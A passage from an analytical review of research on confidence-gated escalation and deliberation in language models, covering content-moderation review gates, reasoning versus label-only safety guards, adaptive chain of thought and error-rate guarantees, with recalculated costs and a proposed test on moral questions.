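- 2: the evidence is inconclusive
- 3: the definition in the policy is inconclusive

Because each answer is a single digit, the researchers can compare the probabilities of the codes directly. They use these probabilities to compute measures including the top probability, the margin and the entropy. They also record whether the answer was code 2 or 3, and the model's stated confidence, both as a number from 0 to 100 and as a level from "very low" to "very high".

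A second, much simpler model then learns to predict whether the first model's answer is right. It multiplies each measure by a weight and adds up the results. Training chooses the weights that bring this sum closest to 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, with a penalty for large weights because many of the measures overlap. The sum is then converted into a probability, and a person reviews the case if that probability is below the threshold. To set the threshold, the researchers tried values from 0.35 to 0.70 on held-out training data and kept the one with the lowest cost, which was usually close to 0.5.

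Most of the moderation answers were right, so the researchers discarded many of the right ones to give the second model a more balanced training set. As a result, when that model predicts a 50% chance that an answer is right, the actual chance in ordinary use may differ. The paper does not report expected calibration error (ECE).

Bachar and colleagues tested the gate on two datasets. One has 1,680 English texts with labels for hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence. The other has 1,500 short videos in 12 languages, with labels for violence and death, for drugs, alcohol and tobacco, and for children's content. The table compares the AUROC of the best single measure with that of the combined predictor.

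| Moderating model | Text, single → combined | Video, single → combined |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 0.84 → 0.93 | 0.84 → 0.89 |
| gpt-4o | 0.90 → 0.91 | 0.85 → 0.84 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 0.91 → 0.92 | 0.85 → 0.84 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.82 → 0.88 | 0.75 → 0.68 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.86 → 0.90 | 0.67 → 0.69 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.83 → 0.86 | 0.63 → 0.66 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.90 → 0.92 | 0.74 → 0.74 |
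| Qwen3-32B | not tested | 0.75 → 0.75 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | not tested | 0.71 → 0.71 |

On text, combining the measures helped every model, but the gain was large only where the single measures were relatively weak. On video, it helped three models and hurt the other six, some slightly and some clearly. Video had about 800 training examples, compared with 3,500 for text, and each video test contained only 45 errors, so small differences in the video results mean little.

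### Did the gate save money?

Bachar and colleagues report that their gate reduced the cost of moderating text with gpt-4o-mini by 71%, from $132 with the best single measure to $38. But by their own figures, trusting every answer without a gate would have cost $127, less than the single-measure gates, which cost $132 to $138.

The $38 is also too low to be a real cost. The text test contained 150 errors, so a total of $127 implies about $0.85 per missed error. A review costs about 64% of that, or $0.54, according to the paper. A perfect gate would send only the 150 errors to reviewers, so the lowest possible cost at these prices is $81.

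The problem is in the cost formula. If m is the cost of a missed error and r the cost of a review, the paper uses

cost = m × missed errors + (r − m) × caught errors + r × right answers sent to review

Catching an error already lowers the first term, because there is one fewer missed error. The formula then subtracts m again in the second term, so it counts the saving from each caught error twice. This gives the perfect gate a negative cost, about −$46. The mistake seems to come from mixing two valid methods. The term r − m is correct if costs are measured relative to trusting every answer, but then missed errors should add nothing and trusting every answer should cost $0.

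Plain accounting charges once for each missed error and once for each review:

cost = m × missed errors + r × all answers sent to review

The published cost and the number of reviews together imply how many errors each gate caught, which makes it possible to recompute the costs for gpt-4o-mini:

| | Trust every answer | Best single measure | Combined predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers sent to review | 0 | 331 | 148 |
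| Errors caught (implied) | 0 | about 103 | about 100 |
| Published cost | $127 | $132 | $38 |
| Recomputed cost | $127 | about $219 | about $123 |

The combined predictor saves about $4 compared with no gate, but the true saving could be zero because the published inputs are rounded. The saving is small because a review in this example costs 64% as much as an error, so reviewing saves money only if more than 64% of the reviewed answers are wrong. About 68% were wrong with the combined predictor, but only 31% with the single measure.

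For the other six models tested on text, the combined gate costs about $128 to $164 by the same calculation, more than trusting every answer. On video, it costs at least as much as trusting every answer. These gates might do better with other thresholds. With a calibrated predictor, counting the savings twice moves the best threshold from 0.36 to 0.68, so a developer who minimizes the published formula will send too many cases to review.

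The comparison between gates still holds. For gpt-4o-mini, the combined predictor caught almost as many errors as the best single measure with fewer than half the reviews. It also still carries a lower total burden than the single measures for six of the seven models on text, with Qwen3-14B as the exception. Its value depends on how serious a missed error is compared with a review. If one missed error is as bad as five reviews, trusting every answer is as bad as 750 reviews, compared with 566 for the single-measure gate and 398 for the combined gate. In safety work, missed errors may well be worse than that.

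Bachar and colleagues say that changing the cost of a review relative to an error does not affect their conclusions, but their supporting table doesn't fit their formula. If the decisions stay the same, the formula's cost must rise as reviews become more expensive. For gpt-4o-mini, however, the table's cost falls from 78 to 38 when a review goes from 40% to 64% of the cost of an error, then rises to 178 at 90%.

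All of these calculations also assume that the reviewer is always right, which a gate that triggers deliberation can't assume.

### Missing evidence and unclear policies

Codes 2 and 3 are meant to show why the model is unsure. Suppose the policy bans videos that promote alcohol to children. If a cartoon character drinks from an unlabeled bottle and the transcript is missing, the moderator needs more evidence. If the character is clearly advertising alcohol-free beer, the moderator has all the facts, but it may be unclear whether the policy bans the video.

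When the evidence is inconclusive, the system should look for the video's transcript or pass the video to someone who can judge the context. When the policy is unclear, the people responsible for it should decide what the rule is, because a reviewer who decides only this one video leaves the next reviewer free to decide the opposite. Bachar and colleagues send cases with inconclusive evidence to senior reviewers and use unclear definitions to prompt policy changes or retraining.

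Uncertainty from missing evidence has been labeled aleatoric and uncertainty from unclear policy epistemic, but these labels are debatable. The system could obtain a missing transcript, which makes that uncertainty look epistemic. If the policy has a real gap, the model has no existing rule to learn. The distinction between missing evidence and unclear policy is more useful in practice than the labels.

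Longer reasoning is more likely to help when the evidence and policy are sufficient to decide the case but the fast answer left out something relevant, such as an exception for educational videos.

It is less clear that models choose the right code. Removing codes 2 and 3 from the predictor raised the published cost, most visibly for two Gemini models, but this shows only that the codes help predict errors. If the reviewers' labels were all "yes" or "no", an inconclusive answer would always count as wrong, and the codes would predict errors partly by definition. Bachar and colleagues do not report whether evidence was missing when a model chose code 2, or whether the policy was unclear when it chose code 3. Models used these codes in fewer than 5% of cases.

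### What does reasoning do to a moderator's confidence?

Bachar and colleagues also had the models write three reasoning steps before answering. This made the models more confident and worsened their calibration, so the reported results use direct answers only. The paper gives no figures for the effect.

*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) supports the finding. It compares a guard that gives only a label with one that reasons first. The label-only guard had an ECE of 4.3%, which scaling with a single temperature reduced to 1.5%. For the reasoning guard, 99.8% of the scores were at zero or one, so changing a gate's threshold would make almost no difference. The likely cause is that the written reasoning has already almost determined the verdict, as suggested earlier for answer entropy in vision models.

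Extreme scores also cause problems for guards without a gate. A company may require that its guard block at most 1% of harmless requests. Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, found that under this limit a small label-only guard caught 44.8% of harmful items, while a reasoning guard caught 10.1%. If many harmless and harmful requests share the highest score, no threshold can block one group without the other. But the two guards had different architectures, so reasoning may not explain the whole gap. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) also reports that in safety and hallucination detection, reasoning improved overall accuracy but could reduce the share of problems caught when false alarms had to be rare.

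### Does reasoning improve the verdict?

Na's main experiment tested whether reasoning helps guards make better decisions. Na used 127,465 conversations, each with safety labels and a written justification, to train two versions of the same small Llama model. One wrote its reasoning before giving a verdict, and the other gave only the verdict. Average F1 was 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without. With another base model, T5, reasoning reduced F1 from 80.02 to 72.97, though Na treats that result as less reliable.

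Na argues that the reasoning mostly justifies a verdict the model has already reached. When the reasoning guard wrote new chains of thought for the same inputs, the majority verdict changed on 5.08% of them. Na describes this as reasoning overturning about 5% of first verdicts, but the test only compares verdicts reached after reasoning. If reasoning corrected the same initial mistake every time, those verdicts would agree and the correction would not show up in the results. A direct test would compare each of these verdicts with the one the same model gives without reasoning.

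Na's other evidence comes from a probe on the model's activations. The average confidence that an input was harmful was about 0.67 both early in the reasoning and at the verdict. This is consistent with the model deciding early, but the average could also stay the same if confidence rose for some inputs and fell for others.

The equal F1 scores are stronger evidence, at least against making a guard like this reason about every input. They don't rule out a benefit from reasoning about selected inputs. Suppose that, out of 1,000 verdicts, reasoning corrects 20 of the 100 least confident and introduces errors in 20 of the other 900. Accuracy stays the same, but reasoning about only those 100 would keep the 20 corrections and avoid the 20 new errors. Na did not separate the results by confidence. Na also expects reasoning to help more with policies that require several steps or outside lookups,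 which the standard benchmarks rarely test.

### The case for reasoning guards

Several studies credit reasoning with better safety decisions. In *THINKGUARD*, Wen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Llama Guard 3 on safety labels and critiques written by larger models. Its average F1 on four benchmarks was 74.8, compared with 72.3 for the same guard trained only on labels. They attribute the gain to "slow thinking". But the guard gives its verdict before writing the critique, so the critique can't influence the verdict. The result suggests that explanations are useful in training, which is different from deliberating when answering.

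*A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) introduces ARBITER, a guard that reasons before it decides. It writes the best case that a prompt is safe and the best case that it is unsafe, then compares the two to reach a verdict. Ordinary training gives every token equal weight, so a long chain of reasoning can outweigh the single word that states the verdict. ARBITER's training objective instead averages the loss separately for each part of the output, which gives the verdict much more weight.

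They trained models on three datasets and tested each on all three. These are the averages of the nine F1 scores for classifying prompts:

| Reasoning | Ordinary objective | New objective |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.3 | not tested |
| One line of reasoning | 69.7 | 78.9 |
| Cases for both sides | 73.4 | 79.9 |

With the ordinary objective, a single line of reasoning lowered the score in all nine tests. The complete method beat the version without reasoning in eight of the nine, but we can't tell how much of that gain came from the new objective because the table is missing a cell. The comparison within the last column is more informative, since arguing both sides beat a single line of reasoning there in seven of nine tests, by about one point on average. This is slight evidence for making deliberation consider the opposite verdict.

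The clearest evidence that deliberation can help comes from Wen and colleagues' test of GPT-4o, which did not involve training a guard. Reasoning step by step before the verdict raised GPT-4o's average F1 from 64.4 to 71.2, with gains on all four benchmarks. GPT-4o had not been trained specifically for these labels, so its fast answers may have left more room for improvement than those of Na's guards, which had learned from over 100,000 labelled examples. The result is compatible with Bachar and colleagues' finding about confidence, because reasoning can correct some of a model's verdicts while inflating its confidence in all of them. A gate that measures confidence before reasoning starts would avoid that inflation, but a system that uses confidence after reasoning to decide whether to involve a person would not.

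## Does giving extra reasoning to low-confidence cases improve decisions?

Extra reasoning can correct a wrong initial answer or replace a right one with a wrong one. Giving extra reasoning to low-confidence cases improves decisions if it corrects more answers than it makes wrong. The confidence signal's contribution is the difference between this gain and the gain from giving extra reasoning to the same number of randomly chosen cases.

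### What is a gate worth?

Let r be the share of wrong fast answers that deliberation repairs, and s the share of right ones that it spoils. Then

gain = r × errors escalated − s × right answers escalated

Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 fast answers, 200 of them wrong, and has enough computing power to deliberate on 200 cases. Deliberation corrects 60% of wrong answers and makes 5% of right answers wrong. If the system picks the 200 cases at random, about 40 will be errors, and deliberation will add about 16 right answers overall. If it picks the 200 with the lowest confidence, and confidence predicts errors fairly well, 100 might be errors, and deliberation would add about 55.

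| Cases sent to deliberation | Errors among them | Repaired | Spoiled | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 at random | 40 | 24 | 8 | 16 |
| 200 least confident | 100 | 60 | 5 | 55 |
| All 1,000 | 200 | 120 | 40 | 80 |

Random escalation already gains 16 right answers, so a developer who compares the gate only with having no deliberation will overstate what the signal contributes. Its own contribution is

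(r + s) × extra errors escalated

or 0.65 × (100 − 40) = 39 right answers.

Even a good confidence signal helps little if the extra reasoning rarely corrects errors. Suppose deliberation corrects 5% of wrong answers and changes 1% of right answers to wrong ones. If the same 200 low-confidence cases include 100 wrong answers and 100 right ones, deliberation corrects five and makes one wrong, a net gain of four correct answers. Rates this low are plausible for a model that already does its task well, such as the guard models that scored about the same with and without reasoning.

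With reasoning this weak, deliberating on all 1,000 cases would yield a net gain of only 2 correct answers. Deliberation helps in a group of cases only if the share of wrong answers exceeds s ÷ (r + s), which is about 17% for the weak reasoning and 8% for the strong. Among the 800 more confident cases, 12.5% of answers are wrong, so deliberating on them as well would help if the reasoning is strong and do harm if it is weak.

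However good the reasoning is, this gate never examines the 100 errors among the confident answers.

The calculation also assumes that r and s are the same at every level of confidence, which may be false. If confidence is low because the fast answer missed a consideration the model can identify, deliberation may repair more than 60% of such errors. In cases where confidence is low because people disagree, deliberation may mostly replace one defensible verdict with another, and counting the repairs would require deciding which verdict is right.

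### Confidence-gated chain of thought

*Can Confidence Estimates Decide When Chain-of-Thought Is Necessary for LLMs?* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of gate on three open models that let the user choose how much they reason: Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-20B. Each model first answered directly, and if its confidence was below the threshold, it answered again with a chain of thought. The four confidence measures were perplexity, the margin between the two most likely tokens, P(True) and verbalized confidence. The seven datasets covered common sense, general knowledge, mathematics, science and logical reasoning.

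The study compares each gate with random escalation and with an "oracle" that reasons exactly when the direct answer is wrong. The oracle also allows r and s to be calculated, because it can repair wrong answers but never spoil right ones. GPT-OSS-20B was right 54.1% of the time when it answered directly and 85.0% of the time with the oracle, so reasoning repaired errors in 30.9% of all cases. Always reasoning reached only 79.9%, so it must have spoiled right answers in 5.1% of all cases.

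The gates in this table use the best signal for each model. The researchers chose the thresholds using a tenth of the questions, aiming to keep accuracy within one point of what the model achieves when it always reasons.

| | GPT-OSS-20B | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, direct → always reasoning | 54.1% → 79.9% | 67.8% → 83.8% | 57.8% → 79.1% |
| Errors repaired by reasoning (implied) | 67% | 62% | 62% |
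| Right answers spoiled (implied) | 9% | 6% | 8% |
| Best signal | margin | P(True) | P(True) |
| Questions the gate escalated | 68% | 74% | 91% |
| Accuracy lost compared with always reasoning | 0.8 points | 1.0 points | 0.7 points |
| Loss from skipping as many at random (implied) | 8.2 points | 4.2 points | 2.0 points |
| Extra tokens saved | 13% | 19% | 7% |
| Oracle: accuracy (questions escalated) | 85.0% (46%) | 87.9% (32%) | 83.8% (42%) |

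The rates in the worked example are therefore realistic for this kind of question. However, reasoning may not have caused all of the changes. The models sampled their answers, so a second direct attempt would also have changed some of them.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues summarize the result as 25% to 30% less use of chain of thought at about the same accuracy, which holds for the two larger models. The confidence signals also did better than skipping chain of thought at random. The saving in tokens is smaller, probably because the questions a model is confident about need only short reasoning. A developer who wants to reduce computation would therefore do better to measure tokens than how often the model uses chain of thought.

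No confidence signal was best for every model. Margin and perplexity worked well for GPT-OSS-20B, while P(True) and verbalized confidence often did worse than random selection. P(True) was the best signal for Qwen3-32B. With margin or perplexity, the only threshold that preserved that model's accuracy sent every question to reasoning, because most of the scores fell in a narrow range. For Qwen3-8B, no signal beat random selection at all escalation rates, although P(True) allowed a small saving at one threshold.

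The gap between the real gates and the oracle is large. With GPT-OSS-20B, the oracle was five points more accurate than always reasoning and escalated fewer than half of the questions. The real gates kept their accuracy mainly by escalating most questions, including many the model had already answered correctly. With Qwen3-8B, the gate needlessly escalated 51% of all questions and accepted a correct direct answer on only 7%.

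The token savings also depended on the subject. The larger models could use 30% to 50% fewer tokens without losing accuracy on general knowledge and some of the reasoning datasets. They could save few tokens on grade-school mathematics, because direct answers were usually wrong. A moral question may resemble either case, and the study has no separate result to show which.

### Can a model choose before it reasons?

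Choosing whether to reason is harder than choosing when to stop, because the model has not yet produced any reasoning to base the choice on. In *The Zero-Step Thinking*, Tan, He and colleagues (2025) used seven methods, most of them designed for stopping early, to choose between a thinking and a non-thinking mode at the start. They tested three sizes of a reasoning model on mathematics and science.

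Their results for the 7-billion-parameter model on 198 graduate-level science questions show how much the outcome depends on the way confidence is measured. The model scored 47.5% when it always reasoned and 19.2% when it never did. With a gate based on stated confidence, it skipped reasoning on 54.5% of the questions and scored 29.3%, below the 32% or so expected from skipping reasoning on as many questions at random. With a gate based on the token entropy of a trial answer, it skipped reasoning on 26.8% of the questions and scored 48.0%, compared with about 40% expected from random skipping.

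The entropy result overstates the method's benefit, because Tan and colleagues picked its threshold by hand after seeing how different thresholds performed. When they varied the threshold and averaged over all four datasets, even the best method for this model sometimes did worse than random selection. Some of the apparent gains also amount to very few problems. Accuracies on one set of competition problems are all multiples of one fifteenth, so a reported gain of 6.7 points probably means the model solved one more problem.

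The largest model's non-thinking mode did not reliably save tokens, and on the competition problems it used 25% more than the thinking mode. Tan and colleagues suspect that the model restarts its reasoning when prompted to skip it. Choosing between fast answers and deliberation saves tokens only if the fast answers use fewer of them, which a developer has to check by counting.

A gate has more information to use if the model reasons a little first. In *Think Just Enough*, Sharma and Chopra (2025) measured the average token entropy of a first round of reasoning and stopped there if it was low. With three reasoning models, this saved 25% to 50% of the computation with almost no loss of accuracy. With Llama 3.3 70B, an ordinary chat model, entropy was nearly the same for right and wrong answers, so a gate could not have used it to tell which answers needed more reasoning. They attribute the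 difference to the reasoning models' more advanced post-training, but a comparison with one chat model can't establish that.

### What if confidence only recognizes kinds of situation?

In Bailo's October 2026 Doom study, fast decision models of similar accuracy, with AUROCs from 0.60 to 0.89, passed their least confident decisions to a slower reasoning model. To avoid picking the best combination in hindsight, Bailo repeatedly split the games in half, used one half to choose the fast model and the share of decisions to escalate, and measured the result on the other. Escalating the least confident decisions did 13 percentage points better than escalating random ones when the game listed its options in the usual order, and 8 points better when the order was shuffled.

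At a fixed escalation rate of 30% and with the usual order, escalating low-confidence cases instead of random ones improved accuracy by 15 points for the fast model with the most informative confidence. Escalation raised that model's accuracy from 56% to 75%, close to the 76% a perfect selector would reach. Two models that were slightly more accurate on their own, but had AUROCs near 0.60, gained nothing over random selection. The 15-point gain fell to 7 points when the slower model answered without reasoning, so reasoning accounted for about half of it.

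The best signal identified kinds of situation that the model handled badly, not individual mistakes within a kind. The fast model chose correctly in 98% of the situations that called for a fight and in none that called for heading to the exit. Its confidence was high in fights and low near exits, so most of the decisions escalated for low confidence were mistakes.

A confidence gate for moral questions could succeed merely by separating topics. Suppose a model advises well on etiquette but badly on end-of-life care. If its confidence is lower on end-of-life questions, the gate will catch many mistakes, but a rule that always escalates those questions would catch them too, without measuring confidence. A confidence gate should therefore have to beat a simple topic-based rule as well as random selection.

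Escalating a model's least confident cases can work better than escalating random ones and still lower accuracy. One fast model, trained specifically on the game, was right 86% of the time, while the reasoning model it escalated to was right only 69% of the time. Escalating the fast model's least confident 30% of cases lowered accuracy to 84%, which was three points better than random escalation but worse than using the fast model alone.

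Bailo also ran the system in live play and added another control, in which the open gate triggered a fixed instruction to explore instead of the reasoning model. The player covered as much of the map with the fixed instruction as with the reasoning model's plans. The player died about half as often with the reasoning model, but there were only three games per condition, and none reached the exit. A gate's benefit can thus come from interrupting a bad routine rather than from the quality of the reasoning. For moral advice, a comparable control would be a standard reply that asks for more details or sets out both sides.

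All of these results come from a video game in which an answer is right if it agrees with a set of programmed rules. They show how using low confidence to trigger extra reasoning can succeed or fail, but they don't show how often low-confidence moral answers are bad.

### Escalating single steps to a larger model

In a long task, a mistake at one step can ruin the steps that follow. Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026), in *ReDAct*, therefore applied a gate to each step. A smaller model reasons about the situation and proposes an action. If the perplexity of the proposed action is too high, a larger model reasons from scratch and acts instead. These are the results of 400 attempts at household tasks in a text-based simulation, such as heating an object and putting it away:

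| Who chooses the actions | Tasks completed | Cost of running the models |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-80B alone | 68.3% | $9.22 |
| Qwen3-480B takes over at random steps | 76.0% | $13.84 |
| Qwen3-480B takes over at uncertain steps | 79.0% | $15.39 |
| Qwen3-480B alone | 79.3% | $52.44 |

The larger model took over at about 15% of the steps, and the two models together performed almost as well as the larger model alone, at less than a third of the cost. But escalating steps at random produced 7.7 of the 10.7 points of improvement. The remaining three points are about as large as the statistical uncertainty in either figure. Piatrashyn and colleagues report an advantage over random escalation across combinations of models, so the signal probably helps, though less than the comparison with the small model alone suggests.

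A likely reason random escalation works is that the smaller model often gets stuck, for example by repeatedly revisiting the same room, and almost any step by a stronger model can free it.

Extra reasoning may also come too late. In the household tasks, the gate opened mostly late in an attempt, because the smaller model became less certain the longer it continued with a bad approach. Something similar could happen in a long conversation about a moral problem. A chatbot that wrongly assumes in its first reply that the user's partner is lying may become unsure only after several replies have built on that assumption. By then, the user may already have acted on the advice.

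Piatrashyn and colleagues set the threshold so that the smaller model would call a larger one about five times per attempt on average. This controls how much the larger model is used, but it doesn't limit errors. The results can't show what longer reasoning by the same model would achieve, because every escalation used the larger model.

### Are uncertain cases harder to repair?

Evidence on contested judgments comes from school mathematics. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (Burleigh, 2026) used Khan Academy conversations in which students explained their reasoning to a chatbot. Three experts judged whether each student had shown a particular kind of understanding, which produced 2,100 judgments. The experts disagreed on 213 of them, and the majority view counted as right.

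Three small models made the same judgments, gave a justification of up to 25 words and stated their confidence. When confidence was below a threshold, the judgment went to a larger model from the same company, which reasoned at length. The AUROC of the small models' confidence was 0.86 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.76 for GPT-5.4-nano and 0.68 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. All three were less confident, on average, where the experts disagreed. But among these judgments, the AUROC fell to 0.62, 0.60 and 0.51. Confidence helped identify disputed cases but was a weak predictor of whether the model agreed with the majority on them.

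Burleigh also used Cohen's kappa to measure how well the larger models agreed with the experts on the cases they received. A kappa of 0 means chance agreement, and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Small → large model | Cases escalated | Small model's kappa on them | Large model's kappa on them | Large model's kappa on all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 → Opus 4.6 | 139 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.82 |
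| GPT-5.4-nano → GPT-5.4 | 990 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite → Pro | 263 | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.81 |

The larger models did better than the small ones on the escalated cases, so escalation helped. But they were much less reliable on those cases than they were overall, because a good confidence signal selects cases that are difficult for large and small models alike. A developer who estimates r from a model's average performance will therefore overestimate how many errors escalation will repair.

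Much of the cheapest system's performance came from its small model. The Claude combination reached a kappa of 0.80 at 76% lower cost than using Opus for everything, but Haiku alone already reached 0.78. The gate made a larger difference for the GPT pair, raising kappa from 0.68 to 0.76, though it sent nearly half of the judgments to the larger model.

Careful people sometimes disagree about these judgments, as they do about moral ones. But these are much easier to score, since there is a written rubric, and the experts were unanimous on 90% of them. Many moral dilemmas would divide people more, and the small models' confidence was least informative where the experts disagreed.

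### Can a gate guarantee an error rate?

Some methods set the confidence threshold so that the error rate stays below a limit with high probability. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) presents one for language models that judge which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. A cheap model judges first and passes the case to a stronger one if it isn't confident enough. If even the strongest model isn't confident enough, the system gives no verdict.

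To find the threshold, the method needs a set of cases with known human preferences. It starts with a very strict threshold, counts the mistakes among the accepted cases and calculates a plausible upper bound on the true error rate. It then lowers the threshold step by step, as long as this bound stays within the limit.

The upper bound on the error rate matters because a small sample can make a threshold look more reliable than it is. If a threshold accepts ten cases and all ten answers are right, the observed error rate is zero. But a true error rate of 20% would still produce ten right answers in a row about 11% of the time, so the result can't rule that rate out with 90% confidence. It takes 22 right answers in a row to bring the upper bound just below 10%.

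In a test on chatbot conversations, Jung and colleagues wanted the accepted verdicts to match human preferences at least 85% of the time. Accepting GPT-4's verdict whenever its confidence was at least 85% met this target in 0.1% of 1,000 random splits of the data. Their method, which was intended to meet the target in 90% of splits, did so in 91% and gave a verdict on 63% of cases.

Their confidence signal is also relevant to moral questions. To compute it, they show the model examples of several people's past preferences, one person at a time, and average the resulting predictions. On one dataset, this raised GPT-4's AUROC from 0.64 to 0.72. But examples with random labels raised it to 0.71, so most of the improvement didn't come from imitating real people.

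The guarantee covers only the verdicts that the system accepts. The cases on which it gave no verdict were more divisive, with an average human majority of 82% compared with 90% for the others. In moral advice, those are the cases that deliberation is supposed to help with.

Applying the method to moral questions would also require some strong assumptions:

- **Labels.** If the labels are majority opinions, the guarantee limits departures from the majority and not moral mistakes.
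- **Similar cases.** The labelled examples must resemble the questions that users later ask. Jung and colleagues found that their guarantee survived a switch to replies from unfamiliar chatbots, but a move from roommate disputes to medical consent would be a much larger change.
- **A sensible ranking.** Errors should become more common as the threshold falls. If the most confident answers include many shared misconceptions, even the strictest threshold may fail, and the system will then accept nothing.

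Even if all of these conditions hold, the limit applies to the average error rate over all accepted cases. Suppose 90% of those cases concern etiquette, with an error rate of 1%, and 10% concern end-of-life care, with an error rate of 41%. The overall error rate is 5%, so the system meets a 5% limit while often giving bad advice on the questions that matter most. A developer could set a separate limit for each topic, but would need enough labelled cases in each.

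### Guarantees for longer reasoning

*PAC Reasoning* (2025), where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", applies a similar idea to a single model's choice between thinking and non-thinking modes. It sets the threshold so that, with high probability, skipping some of the reasoning lowers performance by no more than the user allows.

*Anytime Safe PAC Efficient Reasoning* (2026), which develops a related method, measures performance loss against the thinking model's answers rather than the correct answers. If the thinking model is wrong on 20% of questions and the gate adds at most 3 percentage points of loss, the total error can be up to 23%. The paper justifies this choice by arguing that people who use a reasoning model already trust its performance.

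Guaranteeing that a gate will match the verdicts the model reaches after long reasoning is a reasonable goal for a developer who only wants to save computing power. On moral questions, however, we still need to test whether deliberation gives better answers. A gate could keep this guarantee perfectly and still reproduce every bad verdict that the model reaches after long reasoning.

In *Conformal Thinking*, Wang, Suresh and colleagues (2026) control when a model stops reasoning. Their system stops the model when it is confident enough, or when its confidence is rising too slowly to make a right answer likely. They use labelled questions to set both thresholds, so that the system stays within chosen limits on how often it stops with a wrong answer or gives up on a question it would have solved. In their tests, as few as 50 labelled mathematics problems were enough to keep the error rates within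 these limits in most runs. When they set the thresholds without correcting for the small sample, the error rates often exceeded the limits.

The rule for giving up could be useful in moral advice. If a model has been reasoning about whether someone should report a relative to the police and is no more confident than when it started, more reasoning may be pointless, and the system could ask a question or present both sides instead. But the guarantee again requires labelled answers and holds only if the risk of error changes steadily with the threshold. Wang and colleagues tested it only on mathematics and science, and they note that existing signals cannot stop reasoning early on less structured tasks.

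### What would a test on moral questions need?

None of these studies reports whether deliberating only on low-confidence cases improves moral decisions, but evidence from other tasks suggests how to test it. Researchers could begin with mistakes that almost any moral view would recognize, such as false factual claims. They would record the model's fast answer and confidence for each case, then have it deliberate on every case, including the confident ones. This would show how often deliberation corrects wrong answers and spoils right ones at different confidence levels, which researchers can't learn if the model deliberates only on low-confidence cases. The rate of spoiled answers needs particular attention because models often gave up confident moral answers under social pressure.

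A study would need to compare giving extra reasoning to low-confidence cases with giving it to randomly chosen ones, to show whether confidence helps select the right cases. Selecting cases by topic would show whether confidence does more than identify difficult subjects. A second fast answer to the same question would show how many verdicts change without extra reasoning. The judges who score the answers should not know which ones came after deliberation, since a longer justification might make the same verdict look better.

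Such a trial also has to be large if the benefit is small. With 1,000 questions, the strong reasoning in the worked example would repair 60 of the escalated answers and spoil 5, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. The weak reasoning would repair 5 and spoil 1. If repairs and spoiled answers were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time, so the trial could not show that the gate helped. With 5,000 questions and the same rates, the weak reasoning would repair 25 answers and spoil 5, which would happen by chance less than once in a thousand trials.
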